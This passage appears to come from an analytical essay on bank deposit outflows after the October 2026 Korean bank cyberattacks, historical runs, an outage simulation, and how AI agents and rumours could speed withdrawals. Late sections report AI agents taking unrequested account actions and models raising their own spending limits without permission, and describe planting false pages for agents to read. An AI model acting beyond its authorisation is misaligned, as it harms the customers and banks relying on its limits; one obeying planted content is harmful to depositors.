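But 30 September is an awkward starting point because it was the end of a quarter and came a few days after Chuseok, the autumn holiday for which many employers pay bonuses. The Bank of Korea, the central bank, thinks those bonuses helped hold down household borrowing in September, according to 문 (2026), in *10월 은행 가계대출 5조원 증가···기타대출 3개월 만에 늘어*. They probably also raised bank balances, so some of the money would have left in October anyway.

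Demand deposits at these five banks have often fallen steeply without any wave of attacks. Yu's *Faster 'Haeksim Deposit' Outflow... Increasing Pressure to Raise Loan Interest Rates* reports a large fall in October 2022, and Asia Economy's *Is the Wait Over?* reports a smaller one in October 2024. A year before the attacks, depositors were moving money into shares and property, according to The Star's *South Korean bank deposits fall, overdraft loans rise* (2025). The biggest fall in more than six years came in July 2026, after the Bank of Korea raised its base rate from 2.5% to 2.75%. 임's *금리상승기 예금으로 몰리는 뭉칫돈…5대은행, 한달새 42조↑* (2026) describes companies and households moving idle cash into fixed-term deposits that month to earn more interest.

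| Period | Fall in demand deposits, trillion won | Share of starting balance | Usual explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 29.1 | 4.4% | Rising interest rates |
| October 2024 | About 10 | 1.6% | Savers locking in interest rates before they fell |
| 1–23 October 2025 | 20.2 | 3.0% | Purchases of shares and property |
| July 2026 | 56.4 | 7.8% | Better rates on fixed-term deposits |
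| 1–11 October 2026 | 20.1 | 3.0% | Cyberattacks |

Every period in the table starts just after the end of a quarter, which makes a 3% fall in October look fairly ordinary. This doesn't prove a seasonal pattern, because newspapers write about deposits mainly when they fall a lot.

About as much money left in 11 days in 2026 as in 23 days in 2025. At the 2025 pace, deposits would have fallen by 9.7 trillion won in 11 days. They fell by 10.4 trillion won more than that, or 1.5% of the starting balance, which may have been due to the attacks or to something else.

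Comparing October with July leaves much less of the fall to attribute to the attacks. Financial News' *From a roller-coaster KOSPI to safer deposits* (2026) puts July's fall at 40.8 trillion won by about the 24th. At that pace, deposits would have fallen by 18.7 trillion won in 11 days, which leaves only 1.4 trillion of October's fall unexplained. June does not follow a quarter-end, and Jeong's *Demand deposits at 5 major banks shed 15 trillion won* (2026) reports that 15 trillion won left in two weeks that month as small investors bought shares. June's pace would leave about 8 trillion of October's fall unexplained. The attacks may therefore account for between almost none and about half of October's fall.

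Even this range is rough, because it assumes that money leaves at a steady rate and only five of the 11 days were ordinary working days. The figures for 2025 are also in dispute. Asia Economy's *Funds Exit Banks and Surge into Stock Market* reports a fall of 50.8 trillion won by the end of that October. If that is right, money left hardly any faster in October 2026 than it had a year earlier.

#### Shares, companies and the missing comparison

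Korean share prices fell sharply in October, and some people saw a chance to buy. A bank official quoted in *5대 은행 가계대출 두달째 증가…주담대도 8개월째 늘어* (이, 2026) thought this was one reason households were drawing on their overdrafts again. People willing to borrow to buy shares would presumably use their savings too. But unsecured personal loans at the five banks grew by less than 0.7 trillion won in October, so the borrowing itself is far too small to explain the fall in deposits, and other investors were moving money out of shares and into deposits.

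It's also unclear how much of the money belonged to households, because the total could look the same whether a few hundred companies rearranged their cash or a million frightened families withdrew theirs. Companies held 813 trillion won in Korean banks in August, 35.9% of all won deposits, according to 임 (2026), in *"은행 기업예금 17.6% 급증…자금 유출 위험 대비해야"*. Baek Yeon-ju of the Korea Institute of Finance, a research body, warns in the article that companies are likely to withdraw large balances quickly in a crisis. In July, almost half of the 40.8 trillion won came out of money market deposit accounts, which companies use heavily.

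A better test would compare the banks with one another, but the published total combines all five. Shinhan reported by far the most affected customers, while Woori and NH NongHyup reported no breach. If Shinhan lost 6% of its demand deposits and Woori lost 1%, the attacks would be the obvious explanation, whereas a 3% loss at both would point to the calendar or the share market. The total also excludes money that customers moved from Shinhan to Woori, because it stayed within the five banks.

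### Where the Korean money went

By 11 October both kinds of deposit had fallen, so at least 22 trillion won had left won accounts at the five banks. Some of it may have moved into foreign-currency accounts at the same banks. In mid-October, individuals' dollar deposits reached their highest level in almost five years and yen deposits their highest in two, according to 이 (2026), in *개인 달러예금 4년10개월만에 최대…'빚투' 수요도 꿈틀*. 이 attributes this to the stronger won, which had made foreign currency cheaper. Banks also sold more than 40 billion won of gold bars in about two weeks, but this was only about 0.2% of the fall in deposits.

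Much of the money, or at least a similar amount, soon came back to the banks. *집값 상승·‘빚투’에 10월 가계대출 2.6조 늘어… 은행 예금 11조 ↑* (송, 2026) reports that by late October, bank deposits were up 11 trillion won for the month and fixed-term deposits had grown sharply. It attributes these increases to money returning from the share market. Bank of Korea figures also show deposits rising across the whole banking system in October. At the five banks, demand deposits started to grow again in November, after one month of decline.

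These totals show that the breaches started no run, and that money did not keep leaving as the number of hacked firms more than doubled. It is unclear from the totals whether the customers who left were the ones who returned.

The episode may still have been expensive. Banks pay almost nothing on demand deposits and about 3% a year on fixed-term ones. The attacks seem to explain a shift of at most about 10 trillion won from demand to fixed-term deposits, which would cost the five banks about 300 billion won a year. That is more than twice what Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent on information security the year before the attacks. In response, some banks plan much larger security budgets. The biggest increase for 2027 is to 2.8 times this year's level, according to *탈탈 털린 은행권, 계정·접근관리 대수술* (류, 2026).

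### Slow losses after earlier attacks

The best evidence that cyberattacks cause banks to lose deposits comes from small American banks. Fabian Gogolin, Ivan Lim and Francesco Vallascas compared branches of hacked banks with rival banks' branches in the same local markets. A local recession or a boom in share prices should affect both groups, so this comparison avoids much of what distorts the Korean figures. Deposit growth at the hacked banks' branches fell by about 20 percentage points relative to their rivals' branches.

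That is a large effect. Suppose a hacked bank and a rival each have a branch in the same town with $50 million in deposits, and the rival's deposits grow by 6% over the year, to $53 million. With a 20-point gap in growth, the hacked bank's deposits would fall by 14%, to $43 million. A bank with only a handful of branches would notice a $7 million loss at one of them.

Such a decline isn't necessarily a run, though. American banks report deposits branch by branch only once a year, as of 30 June, so these figures don't show whether a bank lost 14% in a one-week run or about 1% a month because fewer new customers opened accounts. A bank that holds 15% of its deposits in cash can manage a 14% loss over a year by making fewer new loans as old ones are repaid, but the same loss in a week would leave it with almost no cash to meet further withdrawals.

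The small-bank result may also not apply to larger banks. A customer of a two-branch bank may reasonably doubt that it can afford good security, and there is usually a bigger competitor nearby. Capital One ended 2019, the year of its data breach, with about 5% more deposits than it started with. Any withdrawals the breach prompted were too small to keep deposits from growing that year, though many of the victims had no deposits to withdraw.

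This is consistent with the IMF's 2024 estimate that smaller US banks had modest and somewhat persistent deposit outflows after cyberattacks. That estimate is now best read as a description of past attacks, which mostly hit one bank at a time, before AI agents could try hundreds of firms in a fortnight. A customer who left a hacked bank could then assume that the next one was safe. That assumption was harder to make in Korea in October 2026, because the intruders had got into so many kinds of financial firm. Attacks this broad might make people less likely to move their money, since nowhere else is obviously safer, or more likely to want banknotes. The Korean figures are consistent with people being less likely to move their money and give little support to a greater demand for banknotes.

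#### What people say they would do

More bank customers say they would leave after a breach than appear to do so. In a 2016 survey of American consumers by KPMG, an accounting firm, 19% said they would stop shopping at a retailer that had been hacked, even if it fixed the problem. Surveys about banks tend to get similar answers. If a fifth of a bank's customers left after each breach, the sector would have had many more crises than it has.

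TSB's failed computer migration in 2018 provides one of the better measures of how customers react. It was much worse for customers than a data breach, because some couldn't pay bills for weeks and fraudsters took advantage of the confusion. TSB said that 80,000 customers switched to another bank that year, or 1.6% of its about five million customers.

The gap between 19% and 1.6% arises partly because leaving a bank takes more effort than avoiding a shop. A bank customer has to redirect her wages, her rent and a dozen regular payments, and by the time she gets round to it, the bank has usually apologised and the app works again. Survey respondents are also asked only about the breach, so they answer as if it were the only thing on their minds.

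Counts of customers who switch banks miss some of the reaction to a cyberattack. A customer who moves most of her savings elsewhere but keeps the old account open to pay her electricity bill isn't counted as having switched. Surveys about switching are also a poor guide to behavior in a panic, because depositors can withdraw $500 the same day without closing their accounts.

### Half the deposits in three days

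Deposits leave much faster in a real run. An FDIC study published in May 2026 found that three US banks that failed in the spring of 2023 lost about half of their deposits in three business days. That is about 21% of the remaining balance each day, compared with 0.3% a day in Korea.

| Event | What customers feared | What left | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three US banks, 2023 | Losing money above the insurance limit | About half of deposits | 3 business days |
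| Five Korean banks, October 2026 | Perhaps fraud and further attacks; many had other reasons to move money | 3% of demand deposits | 11 days |
| Hacked small US banks | Probably poor security | Growth about 20 points below local rivals' | Unclear; figures are annual |
| TSB, 2018 | Being locked out again | 1.6% of customers | The rest of the year |

The largest depositors led the runs of 2023, and fully insured retail customers mostly stayed. A bank can therefore lose half its deposits while keeping nearly all its customers. For example, a bank might hold $5 billion from 250,000 households with $20,000 each and another $5 billion from 200 companies with $25 million each. If only the companies left, the bank would lose half its deposits but keep 99.9% of its customers.

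This suggests that deposit insurance worked as designed, and that a supervisor checking whether a cyber run has begun should watch the 200 companies before watching the queues at cash machines. Some of the money that left smaller banks in 2023 went to very large ones.

Insured households stayed calm in 2023, but that is weaker evidence of how they would react to an outage. Their cards and apps generally worked while they decided whether to trust the FDIC, so they never faced the open-ended delay that an attack on a sound bank can cause.

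Households can run on a bank, as customers of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, did in September 2007. They queued outside its branches for days after the BBC reported that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. At the time, deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. The bank's website was overloaded, and many savers who couldn't log in went to a branch instead, where television crews filmed the queues. The government ended the run by guaranteeing the deposits.

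It's hard to say how much the website mattered, because the gaps in the insurance alone gave people good reason to run. But to a customer who already suspects the bank is in trouble, a log-in page that fails during a scare looks like proof. An attacker could therefore help turn a scare into a run by taking down the bank's website.

### Runs on strong banks

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied more than 3,000 historical runs on individual banks and found that financially weak banks often failed, while strong ones usually survived. Runs on strong banks sometimes happened because of bad news about the economy or another bank.

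This goes further than the finding in *Bank Failures* that runs did not bring down observably stronger banks. A study that starts from failures can't show how many sound banks survived runs. Research that starts from runs includes those banks and shows that they were common.

That should certainly reassure the owners and lenders of a sound bank that is offline. A cyberattack on a bank doesn't affect its borrowers' ability to repay their mortgages. If the loans are good, they will eventually be repaid, so someone with cash has reason to lend against them until the fear passes.

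Strong banks survived past runs by borrowing from other banks, raising money from their owners and, above all, continuing to pay depositors. A banker facing a run might stack banknotes where customers could see them and keep the doors open late. People who had been paid told their neighbours, some of whom then stayed at home. A bank that is offline can't reassure depositors this way because it can't pay anyone. Depositors can't tell whether it is solvent, and potential lenders can't check its books either.

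Some strong banks in the past stopped paying for a while and recovered, which is closer to what happens in an outage. While payments were suspended, they could open their ledgers to examiners or rival bankers. A bank that is offline can do this only once its systems are back or, if an attack corrupted its records, once it has rebuilt them.

The historical study also sorts runs only by whether the bank failed, so it counts a bank as having survived even if its customers went days without their money.

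So the study is reassuring mostly about the period after a bank's systems are restored with records that people can trust. A sound bank can then pay, borrow and show that it is sound, but every customer who wanted to withdraw during the outage can also do so.

### Why withdrawals might peak after the repair

*Modeling Trust and Liquidity Under Payment System Stress* (Amouzgar, 2026) uses a computer simulation to study what happens next. Amouzgar ran payments at blu Bank, an Iranian digital bank, until 2026, and the model includes many details that a banker might be more likely than an economist to notice, such as the handwritten "cash only" sign that stays by the till long after the card machine is working again.

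The simulated customers try to pay by card in shops they visit regularly. Each payment succeeds, fails or ends in a timeout, when nobody knows whether the money has moved. The chance of success drops during the outage and then recovers, regardless of what customers do. Each customer carries three numbers between 0 and 1:

- trust, which goes up after successful payments and down after failures, with a timeout hurting at least as much as a refusal
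- a "scar", which is the memory of the customer's own failed payments
- "rumor", which is the customer's sense that the whole system is in trouble.

The scar fades over time, and each failed payment adds to it:

scar next period = ρ × scar now + γ if a payment has just failed (up to a maximum of 1)

Here ρ is the share of the memory that survives from one period to the next, and γ is the mark that one failure leaves. Rumor works a little differently, because it comes from other people:

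rumor next period = r × rumor now + (1 − r) × what the customer sees around her

What she sees is a weighted average of how bad the signs are in her usual shops and the share of her acquaintances who have given up on cards. Normal service in a shop counts as 0, a warning as 0.5 and "cash only" as 1. The acquaintances form a "small-world" network, in which most people know their neighbours and a few know someone far away, so news travels quickly.

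In this model, a customer withdraws money only if she has lost so much trust that she avoids paying by card and her "scar" and "rumor" values are each above a threshold. Even then, she withdraws only with some probability, and takes out a fraction of her balance. One declined card never causes a withdrawal.

#### A small example

The delay comes from the slow build-up of rumor. In a hypothetical case, cards fail for six periods. A customer starts with no worries and keeps 90% of her rumor from each period to the next (r = 0.9). What she sees around her scores 0.8 while the signs are up and zero once they come down. Her threshold for withdrawing is 0.5, and she meets the other two conditions throughout.

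| After period | Do cards work? | Rumor if signs come down after period 6 | Rumor if signs stay up until period 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 6 | No, but repaired next period | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 9 | Yes | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 12 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.57 |

If the shops take their signs down as soon as the cards work again, the depositor's rumor level peaks at 0.37 and she never withdraws. If they leave the signs up after the same repair, she crosses the withdrawal threshold four periods later, in period 10.

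Amouzgar sketches a proof of a general version of this. Under the model's assumptions, there are outages in which withdrawals peak after payments are at their worst. The proof does not show that this happens in every outage.

#### What the simulations produced

In every simulation, withdrawals were negligible early in the outage, started once customers had built up enough bad memories, and peaked while the service was recovering. The share of people avoiding cards also peaked late and then fell slowly. When Amouzgar removed the lingering signs, customers went back to normal faster and withdrew less in total.

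He also let customers whose cards failed pay the shop by instant bank transfer, which turned many bad experiences into good ones. This cut the peak share of customers avoiding cards by one or two percentage points and also lowered the peak in withdrawals.

The backup payment channel had a less consistent effect on the total amount withdrawn, and in some cases it did not reduce that total. Customers who could still make transfers could keep shopping, but they stayed active while continuing to worry about the signs and gossip. Once they crossed the threshold for withdrawing, they could easily use the same channel to move their money out.

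#### How much to believe

Amouzgar did not fit the model to any real bank, so the simulations can't be used to estimate what share of deposits would leave or how many days after a repair. The size of every effect depends on numbers he chose. The model has no deposit insurance, central bank or reassuring statements from the bank, except indirectly through how fast the signs disappear.

The main result also follows partly from the model's assumptions. If worry builds slowly and people act only when it passes a threshold, some of them will act late. In an equally plausible model, people rush to withdraw at the first declined card and relax once their next payment goes through, so withdrawals would peak at the start. Choosing between the two models requires hourly withdrawal data from real outages, which banks rarely publish.

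If anything, the model is too mild, because it lets customers who meet its conditions withdraw during the outage. In a real outage that stops transfers and cash machines, they often can't, so everyone who would have left on the first day has to wait and may leave on the day of the repair. Withdrawals would then be delayed even without scars or rumors.

The practical advice still holds despite most of these doubts because it costs little to follow. A bank recovering from an outage should have cash and credit lines ready for the days after the repair, and should keep its crisis team in place after its systems are restored. It should also tell shops quickly and directly that cards are working again, but only once they are. A shopkeeper who takes down a cash-only sign and then sees card payments fail will put it back up and leave it there longer.

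## How AI agents and false rumours could speed up withdrawals

The customers in Amouzgar's simulation withdraw their money only after failed payments and a lot of gossip, and they have to do it themselves. A personal AI agent with access to a customer's account could move the money while she slept. A false rumour could trigger the agent or persuade the customer to withdraw the money herself.

### From a login to an empty account

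An agent needs a way into the account, a rule for when to act and somewhere to send the money.

The crudest way to give an agent access to a bank account is to hand over the username and password, so that it signs in as the customer. The bank may text a code to her phone, but an agent with access to her messages can read it. Read-only access, which budgeting apps already use, is safer because it lets software see balances but not move money.

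If a customer tells an AI agent "keep $2,000 here and put the rest wherever it earns most", the agent only has to compare a few interest rates. An instruction like "move my savings if the bank looks unsafe" is harder to follow, because the agent has to judge the bank's safety from news, share prices, outage reports and online posts, some of which may be false.

The agent needs an account at another bank to send the money to, and opening one usually involves an identity check. It can then transfer the money through the old bank's app, which typically caps transfers and may flag a new payee. In the United States, the new bank can instead pull the money through the Automated Clearing House, which often takes a day or more but can avoid the old bank's limits on outgoing transfers.

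| Step | What the agent needs | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | A login, or a connection the bank approves | Security codes, device checks, read-only access |
| Deciding | A rule about interest or safety | Almost nothing at the bank |
| Sending | An account elsewhere and permission to pay | Daily limits, fraud checks, delays for new payees |
| Settling | A bank with enough cash to pay | The bank running out of liquidity |

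The amount customers could withdraw depends mainly on how many of them have let an agent make payments. Consider a bank with 500,000 household customers who each have $20,000, or $10 billion in total, where half of the agents that can make payments act on an alarming report.

| Customers with an agent that can pay | Leaves on the first day, no limit | Leaves on the first day, $5,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
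| 2% | $100 million (1% of deposits) | $25 million (0.25%) |
| 10% | $500 million (5%) | $125 million (1.25%) |
| 60% | $3 billion (30%) | $750 million (7.5%) |

US commercial banks hold cash worth about a sixth of their deposits, so only the withdrawals in the last row, without a limit, would exhaust a typical bank's cash in a day. With the limit, the agents could still move the full $3 billion in four days, but the bank could use that time to borrow against its securities.

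Companies could withdraw more through AI agents than households. Many already connect their accounting software to their banks and let it send large payments, and companies hold much of the money above the insurance limit. If 200 companies with $25 million each let agents decide when to withdraw their deposits, those agents could move $5 billion, more than all the households in the table combined.

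### Why agents might act together

People hear bad news at different times and interpret it differently, and many never act on it. AI agents built on the same model might read the same article in the same minute and interpret it the same way.

If an ambiguous article about a bank has a 2% chance of convincing an AI agent that the bank is failing, and 50,000 agents judge it independently, about 1,000 of them will move money. If the agents all share one model and the mistake lies in the model, there is a 98% chance that none of them act and a 2% chance that all 50,000 do. The average is 1,000 in both cases, but only the shared mistake produces withdrawals that look like a run.

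Real agents would fall somewhere between these cases, because their owners give them different instructions and a model can answer the same question differently each time. These differences would make the agents' decisions vary in borderline cases, but much less when the model strongly favours one choice.

Agents may also react to one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that the harm from a group of agents then stops being a simple sum, because each agent's action makes others more likely to act. A much simpler version of their idea is:

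share that leaves = share alarmed by the news + *d* × share that leaves

Here *d* measures how strongly agents respond to other withdrawals. If the news alone alarms 5% of agents and *d* is 0.5, then 10% leave. If *d* is 0.9, 50% leave. Nagaraj and Lee add that if *d* rises under stress, agents can start to move together even without shared bad news. Nobody has measured *d* for agents that manage deposits.

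Agents can't see a bank's withdrawals directly, but they can see signs of trouble, such as a slow login page, and their own activity may help cause those signs. If 50,000 agents each check their owner's balance once a minute, the bank receives about 830 requests a second. If all 500,000 customers checked once a day, it would receive an average of about six a second. Even agents that can only view accounts could slow or crash a bank's website, which would make a rumour about the bank more believable.

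### The warnings to Congress and from the Federal Reserve

At a congressional hearing on bank capital in December 2025, Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, said that after AI systems found a weak bank, its deposits would leave in "seconds, not minutes". The quotation comes from Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing, so the wording may not be exact. Johnson also said that reliance on a few large models and common algorithms could make many people's money move in the same direction.

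At a hearing in March 2026, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, imagined a bank run in which everyone's personal AI agent says "get my money out", according to Nimitz Tech (2026), a newsletter on congressional hearings. In June he told the main US bank regulators that they weren't prepared for such a run and needed a plan. He thinks Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds rather than hours with AI agents, according to Banking Dive, a trade publication.

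Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned at a conference in Milan on 16 November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs (Barr 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*). Customers used to have to make transfers themselves, he said, but agents could detect differences in interest rates or "stability signals" and move funds at once. Runs might then unfold in minutes, too fast for banks to manage their cash or for regulators to step in (quoted in Charles 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*).

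Barr said AI agents could speed up bank runs, but he did not say they had done so. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) also reports him saying that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Trading firms have more money, better engineers and more to gain from speed than households do, so their limited use of it is some evidence that households' AI agents won't control many deposits soon.

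About 87% of respondents in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* named AI as a major risk, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). But that figure covers every danger from AI, including a fall in the share prices of AI companies, so it is weak evidence of concern about deposits.

An AI agent would probably take only seconds to decide to withdraw money. Moving the money would take longer, at least for now, because most household agents would still have to pass the bank's checks and find an account to send it to.

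### Why many experts expect no such run soon

Experts interviewed for *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) thought that technical hurdles and depositor inertia would prevent AI agents from emptying people's accounts any time soon. These agents included Muse, Meta's assistant.

There is a good deal of evidence that depositors are slow to move their money. Most TSB customers stayed with the bank after weeks of disruption in 2018, and most insured households kept their deposits where they were during the bank runs of 2023. Customers who have never moved their savings to get a better rate may not set up an AI agent to do it either.

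Once a depositor has set up an AI agent to move her money, the agent keeps running unless she turns it off. Her inertia, which would otherwise keep the money in the bank, may then allow it to leave.

Interest rates give people a reason to take that first step. Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* argues that agents could soon move household cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, into accounts paying 3.3% to 5.0%. On $10,000, that would raise yearly interest from $10 to between $330 and $500. Apollo is an asset manager competing with banks for people's savings, so it has a stake in the idea. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, thinks Apollo's chief economist may be slightly premature. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, goes further and says banks can no longer profit from customers'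 inertia.

Agents that gradually move deposits to get better rates would weaken the experts' other argument, even though this isn't a run and banks could slow it by paying more interest. A customer who uses such an agent has already opened a second account, passed the identity checks and given the agent permission to make payments. If the agent also has an instruction to keep the money safe, most of the technical hurdles are gone before any panic begins.

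### The agents that banks found in October 2026

Some AI agents already have access to customers' accounts. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that major US banks were detecting outside AI agents they had not approved. Bank of America, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo were among the banks trying to contain the risk.

In most cases, customers had given the agents their own login details. This violates the rules of most banks, which require people to log in themselves, but it isn't a break-in. Other cases were harder to explain, with some agents telephoning call centres or appearing to take actions their users had not requested. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to know whether a customer had authorised one.

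| What may have happened | What the bank sees |
|---|---|
| The customer asked for this action | A correct login and an unusual pattern of clicks |
| The customer authorised the agent, but not this action | The same |
| A thief is running an agent with a stolen password | Often the same, perhaps from an unfamiliar device |

The difference matters for refunds as well as for runs. Under US payments law, a customer who gives another person her login is generally responsible for that person's transfers until she tells the bank to stop them. How this rule applies to software that misunderstands an instruction is unsettled.

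Mills's report relies on unnamed sources, and the banks' public statements were more cautious. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although Mills's sources said it had begun to block outside agents. Chase said only that customers should not give their passwords to anyone. Barr repeated in November that major banks had found agents whose consent and instructions they couldn't verify, but he named no banks and may have been relying on the same accounts. Nobody has published how many agents were involved, how many tried to move money or how much they moved.

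In June, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reported a warning from two industry figures that banks' fraud and identity checks were not built for software acting as the customer. A fraud system may look for a login from an unusual place or an unfamiliar way of typing, and an agent the customer has authorised can produce both.

JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi have restricted AI agents, and most banks either allow them read-only access or are moving towards it. Banks have a commercial motive as well as a security one, because agents are the software most likely to show customers that they could earn more elsewhere. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) links the restrictions to growing competition for deposits, including from crypto firms.

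### What attention on Twitter did to deposits

An agent or person watching for signs of trouble will find many on social media. In *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, Gam, Liu and Xu (2026) studied whether attention on Twitter (now X) made US bank deposits less stable between 2009 and 2022. They ended the study period before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed so that they could study ordinary times.

Researchers counted tweets that mentioned the stock symbol of each bank's parent company, then sorted the banks into three groups by how much attention they had received over the previous two quarters. They compared each bank's profitability with the later change in its "non-core" deposits, which depositors are quicker to move. These include fixed-term deposits above the insurance limit and money that brokers place with banks.

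When profits fell, banks at every level of attention lost non-core deposits, but these deposits were 41% more sensitive to profits at banks with medium attention than at banks with little, and 74% more sensitive at the most discussed banks. If a fall in profit made a little-noticed bank lose $10 million of these deposits, the same fall would make a heavily discussed bank lose $17.4 million. Attention made no such difference when profits were better than normal.

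Core deposits did not respond. They include everyday accounts, most savings accounts and insured fixed-term deposits, so they cover nearly all the money of ordinary households. Gam and colleagues suggest that deposit insurance and the trouble of switching banks explain the lack of response.

The researchers think attention matters because depositors know that others are watching the bank too, and fear that those people will withdraw first. Several results support this. The effect of attention was stronger at banks with fewer liquid assets, where late withdrawers would lose more, and when more people had liked or shared the tweets. It was also more than three times as large as the effect of a more negative tone. When Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet in 2017, banks that had received little attention got more of it, and their non-core deposits became more sensitive to profits.

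The study is good evidence that attention makes large depositors who are quick to withdraw react more strongly to real weakness at a bank. It's much weaker evidence about false rumours, since people who tweet a bank's stock symbol are mostly discussing its shares. The data are also quarterly, so they can't show a rush of withdrawals that lasts an afternoon.

### What false rumours have done

False rumours have sent ordinary customers to the bank before. In May 2019, messages on WhatsApp claimed that Metro Bank, a British lender, was about to fail, and people queued at branches in west London, some to empty their safe-deposit boxes. In June 2014, Bulgarians withdrew about 800 million leva (roughly $550 million) from First Investment Bank within hours, after anonymous messages said their money was in danger.

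Both rumours followed real banking problems. Metro Bank had admitted to a serious accounting error a few months earlier and was trying to raise capital. A week before the Bulgarian withdrawals, the central bank had taken control of another large bank after a run. A cyberattack would give a rumour a similar basis. Customers could see that the app was down, and a claim that their money had gone would be hard to disprove the same day.

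AI makes such rumours easier to produce. One person can now make a hundred different posts, a fake screenshot of an empty account and a fake video of the bank's chief executive apologising. In February 2025 two British organisations, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, used AI to write false headlines and make memes saying that customers' money wasn't safe, then showed them to 500 UK bank customers. About a third said they were extremely likely to move their money, and another 27% somewhat likely.

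The two organisations estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move as much as £1 million in deposits. That estimate depends on people doing what they said they would in a survey, but far fewer bank customers leave after real incidents than say they would. If only one in 40 of those who said they would move their money did so, the £10 would move £25,000, and moving £1 billion would cost £400,000. The real cost would probably be higher because the advertisements would keep reaching people who had already seen them, but a hostile government or someone betting against a bank's shares could still afford it.

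An attacker might also publish false information for AI agents to read. A page that causes one popular model to treat a bank as failing could affect every agent that uses the model and reads the page, even if no person believed it. EconoTimes reports that Barr mentioned manipulated inputs as a danger to markets, and they could also cause deposit withdrawals. The attack would be inexpensive, and the bank's own security wouldn't stop it.

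### Slowing withdrawals without causing them

Most of the proposed safeguards slow withdrawals or calm customers, but each can also be a customer's first sign that something is wrong.

#### Limits

A daily limit on what an agent can send would give a bank time to find cash, but the bank has to enforce it. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models could, without a person's permission, raise their own spending limits on cryptocurrency wallets from Circle, a company that issues digital dollars.

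If a bank cuts its daily cap on agents' transfers from $20,000 to $5,000 on the morning after an attack, every agent that watches for signs of trouble will see the cut as one. A $5,000 cap that had always been in place would not give agents that signal.

#### Delays

British banks can hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Large banks in Singapore may hold or reject transfers that would take more than half the money out of a big account within a day. Either power might slow withdrawals by an AI agent, but customers who move their own money out of fear aren't committing fraud, and treating them as suspects would frighten them more. Banks in the euro area have less scope to delay payments because they must offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds.

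US banks generally reserve the right to demand seven days' notice before a withdrawal from a savings account. They almost never use it, because customers would assume the bank had run out of cash.

People may also withdraw early because they fear that withdrawals will be suspended. Some US money market funds used to be allowed to suspend withdrawals when their liquid assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020 investors withdrew faster from funds nearing that level, and regulators abolished the power in 2023. An AI agent could check every minute how close an institution was to such a threshold. A fixed delay on every large transfer to a new account would avoid this problem because it would apply every day, regardless of how much cash the bank had.

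#### Identifying the agents

Barr wants strict authentication, a customer's explicit consent to specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and rules and values built into the agents themselves. If agents had to identify themselves, a bank might see, for example, that 4,000 of the 5,000 withdrawals in the last hour came from one model, and call the company that makes it. The company could then correct a mistake in thousands of agents at once, which is one advantage of a shared model. But if the bank really was in trouble, a company that stopped the withdrawals would be keeping its own users' money there.

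Asking a customer to approve an AI agent's withdrawal can itself alarm her. A message at midnight that reads "Your assistant wants to move all your savings. Approve?" suggests that her bank may be unsafe, and many people would probably approve the transfer. It would be better to ask her before any crisis which payments the agent may make, and to exclude emptying the account.

Nagaraj and Lee give a theoretical reason to set limits in advance. They prove that if nobody can intercept an irreversible action in time, no amount of monitoring makes up for failing to prevent it. An instant transfer nearly meets that condition. Read-only access prevents an agent from making the transfer, while a delay gives the bank or the customer time to cancel it. But a ban on payments by agents may push customers to share their passwords, as many seem to have done already.

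#### Official statements

A quick, specific denial can stop a rumour, especially if customers can check it by using a card or cash machine. But the denial also spreads the rumour to people who hadn't heard it. If 5% of customers have seen the rumour and a tenth of them would leave, the bank loses 0.5% of its customers. If it emails everyone and 1% disbelieve the denial and leave, it loses 1%. On these numbers, emailing everyone makes sense only once the rumour has reached more than a tenth of customers. Before that, the bank would do better to reply where the rumour is spreading.

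Criminals can fake an official statement as easily as a rumour, so customers and agents need a place to check that a statement is real, such as the regulator's own website. Issuing a statement quickly is also dangerous if the bank doesn't yet know the facts, such as whether an intruder has changed any records.

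## Whether second accounts and cash at home reduce or spread the danger

A customer who keeps a week's spending money at another bank or in cash at home can buy food and wait during an outage, without having to decide on the first morning whether to believe a rumour or her bank's denial. British officials have encouraged both precautions since October 2026. But each takes money out of the customer's main bank, so if millions of people followed the advice in the same week, their withdrawals could look a lot like the run they were preparing for.

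### How a run starts in theory

The standard model of bank runs comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983), which shows how a healthy bank can fail because its depositors expect it to.

In a small version of their model, 100 savers each deposit £1 in a bank, which lends the money for two years. Each £1 lent pays £2 if the bank waits until the end, but only £1 if it calls the loan in after one year. Some savers will need their money after the first year, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises £1.25 to anyone who withdraws then.

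If only the 20 savers who need their money withdraw after one year, the bank calls in £25 of loans to pay them. The other £75 grows to £150, and the remaining 80 savers get about £1.88 each, so they were right to wait. If all 100 withdraw after one year, the bank calls in all its loans, pays 80 people £1.25 each and has nothing for the last 20. Anyone who expects this therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others.

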